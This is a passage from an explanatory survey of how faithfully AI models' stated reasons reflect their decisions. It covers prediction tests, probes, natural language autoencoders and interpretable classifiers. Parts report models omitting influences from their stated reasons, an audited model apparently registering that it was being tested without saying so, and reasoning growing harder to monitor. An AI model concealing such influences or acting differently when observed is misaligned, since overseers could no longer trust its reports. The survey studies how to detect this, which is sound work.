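2. The tester picks a similar case from the same data.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first label, and predicts the second label.
4. The predictor tries again after reading the explanation.
5. The tester compares both predictions with the label that the model actually gives the second case.

The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

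gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. If they lower its accuracy, the gain is negative.

The cases came from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes, income, employees leaving a company, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each case is a short written description of features from a table, with two possible labels. The second case differs from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoids describing impossible patients, and keeping the cases similar avoids a problem that an earlier study noticed. If a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, predicting how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill mostly requires knowing what weight it assigns to the bill.

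Explanations from 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, raised the accuracy of five predictors by an average of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The normalized gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the proprietary models. The subject made more difference, with an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

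Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

In the income data, such failures were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, and were not concentrated on race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models have difficulty putting complex criteria into words, rather than that they are hiding a bias. Randomness in the labels explains only part of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely label would reach a gain of 91.0%, while the explanations produced a gain of 34.9%.

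### Whose reasons help

An explanation might help simply because any sensible discussion of a case helps. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same label. The gains, averaged over the top three models in each family, were:

| Family of the model under test | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
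| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations written by other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to a model that knew only the case and the label.

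The remaining advantage is real, but it doesn't have to come from introspection. The same parameters produce the label and the explanation, so a model that gives a lot of weight to age may also tend to mention age, without using any record of how it reached a particular label. Its explanations would then be more useful for predicting its later decisions, whether or not they described how it made the current one.

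*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to new questions, although the size of the effect depended on how the questions were constructed. The explanations also made people more confident, which is useful when an explanation is right but harmful when it points every reader to the wrong answer.

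### Supporting words and wrong labels

Patil compares stated reasons with the evidence in the text, using an outside classifier as the reference. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, labeled and explained about 100,000 texts: film reviews, news stories and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. Patil trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and used their weights to find up to five words in each text that most supported a label and up to five that most opposed it. The table gives the average share of these words that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasons, with logistic regression as the reference:

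| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Opposing words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | right | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Descriptions | wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News | right | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News | wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | right | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Supporting words appear in the reasons more often than opposing ones in every row except for wrongly labeled film reviews when the reference is an SVM, where the order reverses. When the label is wrong, the reasons contain fewer supporting words and more opposing ones than when it is right. Patil calls this difference support-contra asymmetry.

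This pattern could appear even if the model's reasons become more faithful when it errs, because in the experiment the linear classifier's predicted class determines which words count as supporting. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels a review negative because of "slow" and "grim," and the linear classifier correctly labels it positive. A truthful reason would cite those words, and both would count as opposing.

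Patil warns that the comparison does not measure faithfulness to the language model's own process. In a deletion test on the news stories, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% without the linear classifier's top supporting words and 85.4% after random deletions. Those supporting words had little effect on the language model's accuracy, perhaps because other words carried the same information. Deleting the opposing words raised accuracy to 87.7%, so those words had caused some of the model's errors.

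### Useful reasons that explain no decision

Dhaini and colleagues compare reasons written by people, by the model itself and by other language models. They put six labeled examples with reasons into a prompt and measure how accurately the model answers new questions. Averaged over four models, reasons written by GPT-4o-mini led to higher accuracy than the models' own reasons on four of six benchmarks, with one tie. The gap was largest on a test of recognizing sarcasm, where accuracy was 80.1% with GPT-4o-mini's reasons and 55.6% with the models' own. Human reasons were available for two benchmarks and led to the highest accuracy on sentence pairs.

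The comparison concerns teaching value. It can't support any conclusion about faithfulness because every example was a question that the model had originally answered wrongly. Dhaini and colleagues then had the model write new reasons for the correct answer, so the reasons they used support answers that the model did not originally give.

When the models' own reasons were ranked by faithfulness, the examples that scored highest on the editing test raised accuracy by an average of only 0.9 percentage points over randomly chosen ones. On the five benchmarks other than mathematics, the lowest-scoring examples raised accuracy more than the highest-scoring ones, by 2.8 points compared with 1.1, so a reason can evidently improve accuracy without doing well on a faithfulness test. On mathematics, however, the lowest-scoring examples reduced accuracy by 38 points.

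### How good and bad results fit together

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 messages, 950 by their content and 50 by a manager's note attached to them. Its stated reasons cite only the content. An observer who reads them will learn how the model handles nearly all messages, so the reasons will do well in a prediction test on typical cases. They will fail every case in a hint test, which covers only the 50 messages classified by the note.

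The published results can be compatible in the same way. Mayne and colleagues sample ordinary cases, in which a short description names nearly everything that could affect the label. Hint tests select cases in which the answer changed because of something the model was not supposed to rely on. Editing tests measure whether the model used its written reasoning at all, and a reason can predict behavior well even if the model wrote it after deciding.

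Which result matters depends on the reader. A service desk that wants to predict how a model will treat the next similar message can benefit from stated reasons if it can tolerate an error rate of several percent. An auditor looking for a concealed influence should give them much less weight. Mayne and colleagues say that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is critical. Their models had no clear incentive to misreport, and it is unknown whether the result would hold for a model that did.

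### Reading the internal vectors

Evidence from inside the network can reveal an influence that the stated reason omits. One tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's internal vectors. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. The probes did as well before the model had written any reasoning as a language model that read the complete chain of thought, and they did better once the reasoning was finished.

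A probe can show that information is present in a model's internal state, but to show that the model uses it, researchers have to change that state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature for Texas and put in one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento." If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas" as a step, this result would be good evidence that it used the step. Such experiments take a lot of human effort for each prompt, and solver-checked proofs about circuits so far cover only small, rebuilt parts of a model.

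Anthropic's researchers have tried to make this cheaper by translating internal vectors into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model together:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an internal vector in place of a word and writes a short description.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector.
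3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reproduction is close to the original, and penalizes it for drifting away from its initial writing style.

If h is the original vector, ĥ the reproduction and h̄ the average vector, the measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reproduction scores 1, and always guessing the average vector scores 0. Three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

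During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model was registering a test when its output did not mention one, an omission that stated reasons cannot reveal. The researchers also used the descriptions to change the model's output. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, a description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit." The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's internal state. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time.

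Šekrst and Geld object that the training tests whether a description identifies a vector, not whether it correctly explains what the vector does. A code number, for example, could identify a vector without explaining anything about it. The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer first learned from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each vector, and because of the penalty on its style, but neither makes the descriptions true. In the audit, making prompts look more or less like tests changed the descriptions as expected, but the same would happen if the vector merely reflected artificial wording.

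*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results suggesting that the descriptions draw on the verbalizer's own processing rather than that of the model being examined. The verbalizer is also a language model writing a plausible account, so some of the doubts about stated reasons apply to its descriptions.

Anthropic nevertheless has a growing need for such tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains that models now do more of their processing without showing it in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal vectors directly.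 Anthropic acknowledges that the translated descriptions can be wrong. According to Šekrst and Geld, it reads them for themes instead of trusting individual claims, and confirms its findings by independent methods before fully relying on them.

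## Classifiers built so that the reasons enter the decision

A designer can build a classifier that computes its label from the reasons given for it, so nobody has to test whether the classifier used them. With an attribution or a translated internal vector, someone has to check whether it is accurate, because it describes a calculation that would have run the same way without it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for models of this kind. An explanation fitted to a model afterward must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Even an explanation that agrees with the model almost perfectly can misstate what the model uses. For example, a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may give almost the same outputs as a rule based on race,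 because the three are correlated, even though the model does not use race.

This argument applies to surrogate models, which are meant to replace the whole classifier. Narrower claims can be exact without a surrogate. For example, deleting "refund" and "broken" from the message about the kettle changes the toy classifier's label.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 inputs, yet three rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. But Rudin makes this claim mainly for data with naturally meaningful features, such as age. Words are meaningful too, but a text classifier may use tens of thousands of them, and Rudin cites a limit of about seven items that people can handle at once. Replacing the words with a few hundred embedding coordinates makes an exact account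 of the decision shorter, but people can't interpret the coordinates. Designers therefore look for a layer between the text and the label that is both short and readable.

### Sparse sums

One way to shorten a linear classifier is to charge it for using words. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ Σ |wⱼ|

As λ grows, more weights become exactly zero. If only five words have nonzero weights, the score is the bias plus at most five terms, and listing them explains the score completely and exactly. An additive model is more flexible. It replaces each product wⱼxⱼ with a curve fⱼ(xⱼ), and the terms still add up to the score. For example, the first "refund" in a message can add 2.0 to the score and the second nothing.

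Training on the same data can produce models with different explanations, each exact for its own model. If "refund" and "want" always occur together, the L1 penalty is the same whether one word gets all the weight or the two share it, so training may produce either model.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting AI-written text. One was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, using more than 930 style features, such as punctuation marks and parts of speech. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 77.9 on texts similar to its training data, while Gemma-2-2B, a neural language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 98.0.

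### Predicting from selected words

In a select-then-predict model, a selector chooses some of the document's words, called the rationale, and a predictor computes the label from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), by Lei and colleagues, introduced the design. The rationale must be short and sufficient for the label, but the training data includes no examples of good rationales. As *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) explains, the two parts are trained together, and the selector learns to pick words that help the predictor find the correct label. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) introduced FRESH, which trains the two parts separately.

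In both versions, the predictor cannot use a word that the selector leaves out. That word can still influence which other words the selector picks, because the selector reads the whole document.

Such models can be accurate even when the predictor sees very little of the text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) report that the original design was 97.5% accurate on hotel reviews rated for service, although the predictor saw only 11% of the words. But those words overlapped little with the ones people had marked as evidence (F1 score of 33.5), so it is unclear how the predictor found the label.

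### How a selector can signal the label

The selector's choice of words may itself encode the label, as in the trick with periods and commas that EVAL-X was designed to catch. A selector could first classify the message, then pass on "the" if it is a complaint, such as the message about the kettle, and "a" if it is not. The rationale would correctly show the only word the predictor saw, but that word would not be evidence of a complaint.

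*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the document fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, a selector can encode the label in its choice of at most one feature. Designers usually reward short rationales, so training can favor a single word that acts as a code for the label over three words that are real evidence for it.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal definition. A selector does not leak the label if

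P(label | selected words) = P(label | selected words, and this selector chose them)

Suppose half of all messages are complaints and nearly every message contains "the." Seeing the word leaves the probability of a complaint at about 0.5, but knowing that the selector chose it raises the probability to 1.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such rationales Trojan explanations. They tested for them by training another classifier to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. The figures are percentages.

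| Texts | Chance | Lei and colleagues' design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

Separate training reduced the signal for reviews and news but did not remove it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the result does not prove the predictors used the positions. A selector that chose words only for their content would also produce a pattern if, for example, unhappy reviewers tended to put their verdict at the end.

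A selector can also mislead without using a code. In another of their examples, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran," then pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor's step looks sensible, but the selected word doesn't show the selector's real reason for the classification.

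### Closing the selector's leak

Liu and colleagues had a selector pick a random tenth of each beer review and trained a predictor on these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor did not do well on new reviews, so it had probably memorized accidental patterns. When the selector and predictor are trained together, training rewards the selector for supplying such patterns. In one case, it selected only a period from a positive review.

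Their remedy adds an attacker, a third network that picks words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a period as a sign of a positive review, the attacker gives it the period from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor toward 50% on whatever the attacker picks. The predictor can still learn to treat genuine praise as a sign of a positive review. If the praise came equally often from the selector, with a target of 100%, and from the attacker, with a target of 50%, the predictor would settle on 75%.

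After this training, attacks succeeded about half the time, close to chance. Agreement with human rationales rose in all nine comparisons with the original design on beer reviews, by up to 9 points, and accuracy never fell.

Other methods try to stop the predictor from learning a code in the first place. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe one called REAL-x, which trains the predictor on randomly thinned inputs before it trains the selector. The predictor then has to cope with any possible selection, which is difficult for long inputs. Their own method trains both parts together but fills the gaps with random values:

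zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ

Here mⱼ is the share of feature j that reaches the predictor, and x̂ⱼ is a random value of that feature from the data. Fixed blanks can act as signals. If a café's sales depend on whether the day is warm, a selector can blank out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor learns that a blank means warm. Replacing the temperature with a random one instead makes this much harder. Ellinson and colleagues found no leakage in their experiments, but none of them used text. The method also weakens the original guarantee, because a feature with mⱼ = 0.1 still partly reaches the predictor.

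Even with these remedies, a selector could still base its decision on "Iran" but pass along "disappointed." Hsia and colleagues found a second way to defeat EVAL-X by querying copies of it for words that signal a chosen label. The resulting rationales passed both of EVAL-X's measures once they reached 50 word pieces.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the predictor label the full document first. A selector then picks supporting words, and the predictor must assign the same label when given only those words. Accuracy cannot fall, because the original prediction stands. But the check shows only that the selected words are enough for the label, and the decision on the full document may have depended on other words.

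### Concepts between the text and the label

A concept bottleneck model scores a set of readable concepts and computes the label from those scores alone. For the message about the kettle, a small one might calculate:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bias) | | | −1.00 |
| Reports a defect | 0.9 | +1.5 | +1.35 |
| Asks for money back | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.80 |
| Expresses thanks | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
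| **Total** | | | **1.75** |

A user who disputes a concept can correct it and see how the decision changes. Setting "asks for money back" to 0 gives −0.05, so the message no longer counts as a complaint. The design also helps with consistency, since two messages with the same concept scores must get the same label. The concept detectors determine whether "I want a refund" and "I want my money back" get the same scores.

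Language models can supply the concepts. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which extract concepts such as "food quality," then repeatedly extract more from examples with large errors. This repetition is expensive, and the tests used only about 250 examples. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such concepts have no standard form, and instead uses simple adjectives because language models are good at judging whether an adjective fits a text.

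*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) describes a classifier that learns its concepts during training. Small modules added to a language model convert the vectors at several layers into concept activations, and the final step computes the label from those activations. Other language models name the concepts afterward. The paper compares this classifier with ordinary ones, using RoBERTa for emotions and news and ModernBERT, a newer relative, for toxic comments.

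| Task and measure | Ordinary classifier | Concepts and classifier trained together | Concepts added to a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions, average F1 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| News topics, accuracy | 94.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Toxic comments, F1 | 71.6 | 70.8 | not tested |

The bottleneck reduced performance most on the emotions, especially rare ones. Adding concepts to a trained classifier reduced performance less, but the classifier's internal vectors already separate the labels, so a concept may add little information beyond the label.

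Explanations also varied in length by task. With joint training, the ten most active concepts accounted for 96% of the activation on toxic comments but 13% on emotions.

To check that the concepts mattered, Ranjbar and colleagues removed the ten that most supported each emotion. The emotion's probability fell by 0.283, compared with 0.001 when they removed ten random concepts. The test was almost certain to succeed, because the model adds up the concepts' contributions to get the score. The gap was even larger in a version trained without the penalties meant to keep concepts distinct. The test does not show whether the concepts' names are right.

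Rescaling the concepts also made the toxicity classifier more consistent. The trained model stayed fixed, and the only newly learned parameters were a multiplier for each concept and a small correction to the bias. Replacing one identity term in a comment with another then changed the score by 0.24 on average, down from 0.45, while F1 fell by about one point.

### What a concept score can hide

A score such as 0.83 can contain information beyond the concept it is named for. A detector for "expresses thanks" could give 0.83 to polite complaints and 0.82 to other polite messages, and the final step could learn to use the difference. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young."

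*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this as task leakage. If c is a concept's true value, ĉ the model's score for it and Y the label, there is leakage when

I(ĉ; Y) > I(c; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Scores can also leak information about other concepts. Some models have a more obvious gap, because their final step receives an unrestricted vector alongside the concepts.

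*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* detects task leakage by training one linear classifier on the true concept values and another on the model's scores. If the second predicts the label better, the scores contain information about the label that the true values don't. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that leakage in artificial data depends strongly on the number of features and concepts.

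A low leakage score does not show that the concepts enter the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reported task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck on images and 0.002 for a variant called ECBM. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Leakage measures also require true concept values, which do not exist for concepts that a network learns on its own and another model names.

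Rounding the concept scores reduces the leak. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes hard bottlenecks, which turn each score into yes or no before computing the label, so 0.83 and 0.82 both become "yes." Ten yes-or-no answers can still form 1,024 patterns, so a detector's wrong answers could encode the label. But a person who reads the message can notice a wrong answer, while they couldn't tell whether a score of 0.83 should have been 0.82.

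### Questions and internal features

Yes-or-no questions can also serve as the readable layer. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024) builds a text vector from a language model's answers to a list of questions. In a neuroscience task, 29 questions did better than an older readable representation with 985 features.

General-purpose vectors need many more questions. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arranged questions in four levels, from 213 broad ones to 13,914 specific ones, and tested the vectors on text similarity, clustering and search. Using more questions improved the results but left more to read. The third level, with 3,462 questions, offered the best balance.

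To shorten an explanation, Oda and colleagues replace specific questions with broader ones. In one example, a question about health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" The vector still contains the answers to the specific questions, so the shorter explanation is no longer exact. The answers are also less direct than they look, because the program predicts them from an ordinary dense embedding instead of asking a language model each time.

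Sparse autoencoders look for readable features inside a network. They rewrite a dense internal vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, from which they can approximately rebuild the original. Dugan and colleagues turned these features into a detector for AI-written text:

1. A language model describes each feature in at most 20 words, based on texts that activate it to different degrees.
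2. Using only the description, the model predicts how strongly other texts activate the feature.
3. The program keeps features for which the correlation between predicted and actual rankings is at least 0.7.
4. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty computes the label from the remaining features.

They compared F1 scores on texts similar to the training data and on two collections of less familiar texts:

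| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma trained for the task | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Readable features of that Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Readable features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The readable version of the trained detector lost about one point on similar texts. On the COLING test, features of the original Gemma did far better than the neural detector. The gain may come from using the original Gemma rather than from making its features readable. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers on such features matched but did not beat linear classifiers on dense vectors.

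The features also helped explain why every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained to recognize AI-written peer reviews was suspiciously close to perfect. One feature, which responded to double colons after bold headings, was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. An auditor can decide whether a detector should rely on this formatting.

The descriptions are less reliable than the arithmetic. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello," the description "the word Tom" is too broad, but it will still pass the test perfectly if every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello." In an informal check, about half the descriptions were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

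Dugan and colleagues also had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. For the selected features, calculated importance correlated with the actual change in the score at about 0.8 on peer reviews, but at only 0.41 to 0.62 on the more varied COLING texts.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) converts each feature's value to 0 or 1 before applying logistic regression. As with hard concepts, this limits the information that a feature's exact value can pass to the classifier.

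### Prototypes

A prototype network adds up weighted similarities to learned prototypes, as ProtoSurE does, but it is the classifier itself and not an imitation:

score = b + Σ wₖ × similarity(x, prototypeₖ)

*This Reads Like That* (2023) applies the idea to text. The contributions are exact, but a reader may not know why two sentences count as similar. "The room was spotless" may be close to a training sentence because both mention cleanliness, or because both are short and cheerful.

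Newer work builds prototypes into language models. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with prototypes. During training, some prototypes came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman," and the model did well on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), a user can calculate how much each prototype adds to the score of a possible next word, or switch the prototype off. If the next word is a label, the calculation gives each prototype's exact contribution to the decision. A language model again names the prototypes after training, and the paper treats these names only as lightweight summaries.

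### Where the guarantee stops

All these classifiers have the form

label = g(h(x))

where h turns the text x into a readable layer and g computes the label from that layer. When g is a short sum, an explanation of its calculation can be exact. When h only counts words, the explanation is exact all the way back to the text. But when h is a selector, a concept detector or a language model with a sparse autoencoder, it can be as hard to follow as the black box it was meant to replace. Its outputs then need the same tests as any other neural classifier's, including rewordings, deletions and checks for leaks.

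The readable layer makes some of those tests easier because anyone can read a message and judge whether it asks for money back. Reading the message wouldn't show whether "refund" added 2.0 to a neural classifier's score. Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle came broken, but I don't need a refund," and the detector gives "asks for money back" a score of 0.9 because it responds to the word "refund." The classifier uses that 0.9 to compute the label, so the explanation is faithful to the final step, but a reader can see that the customer did not ask for money back.
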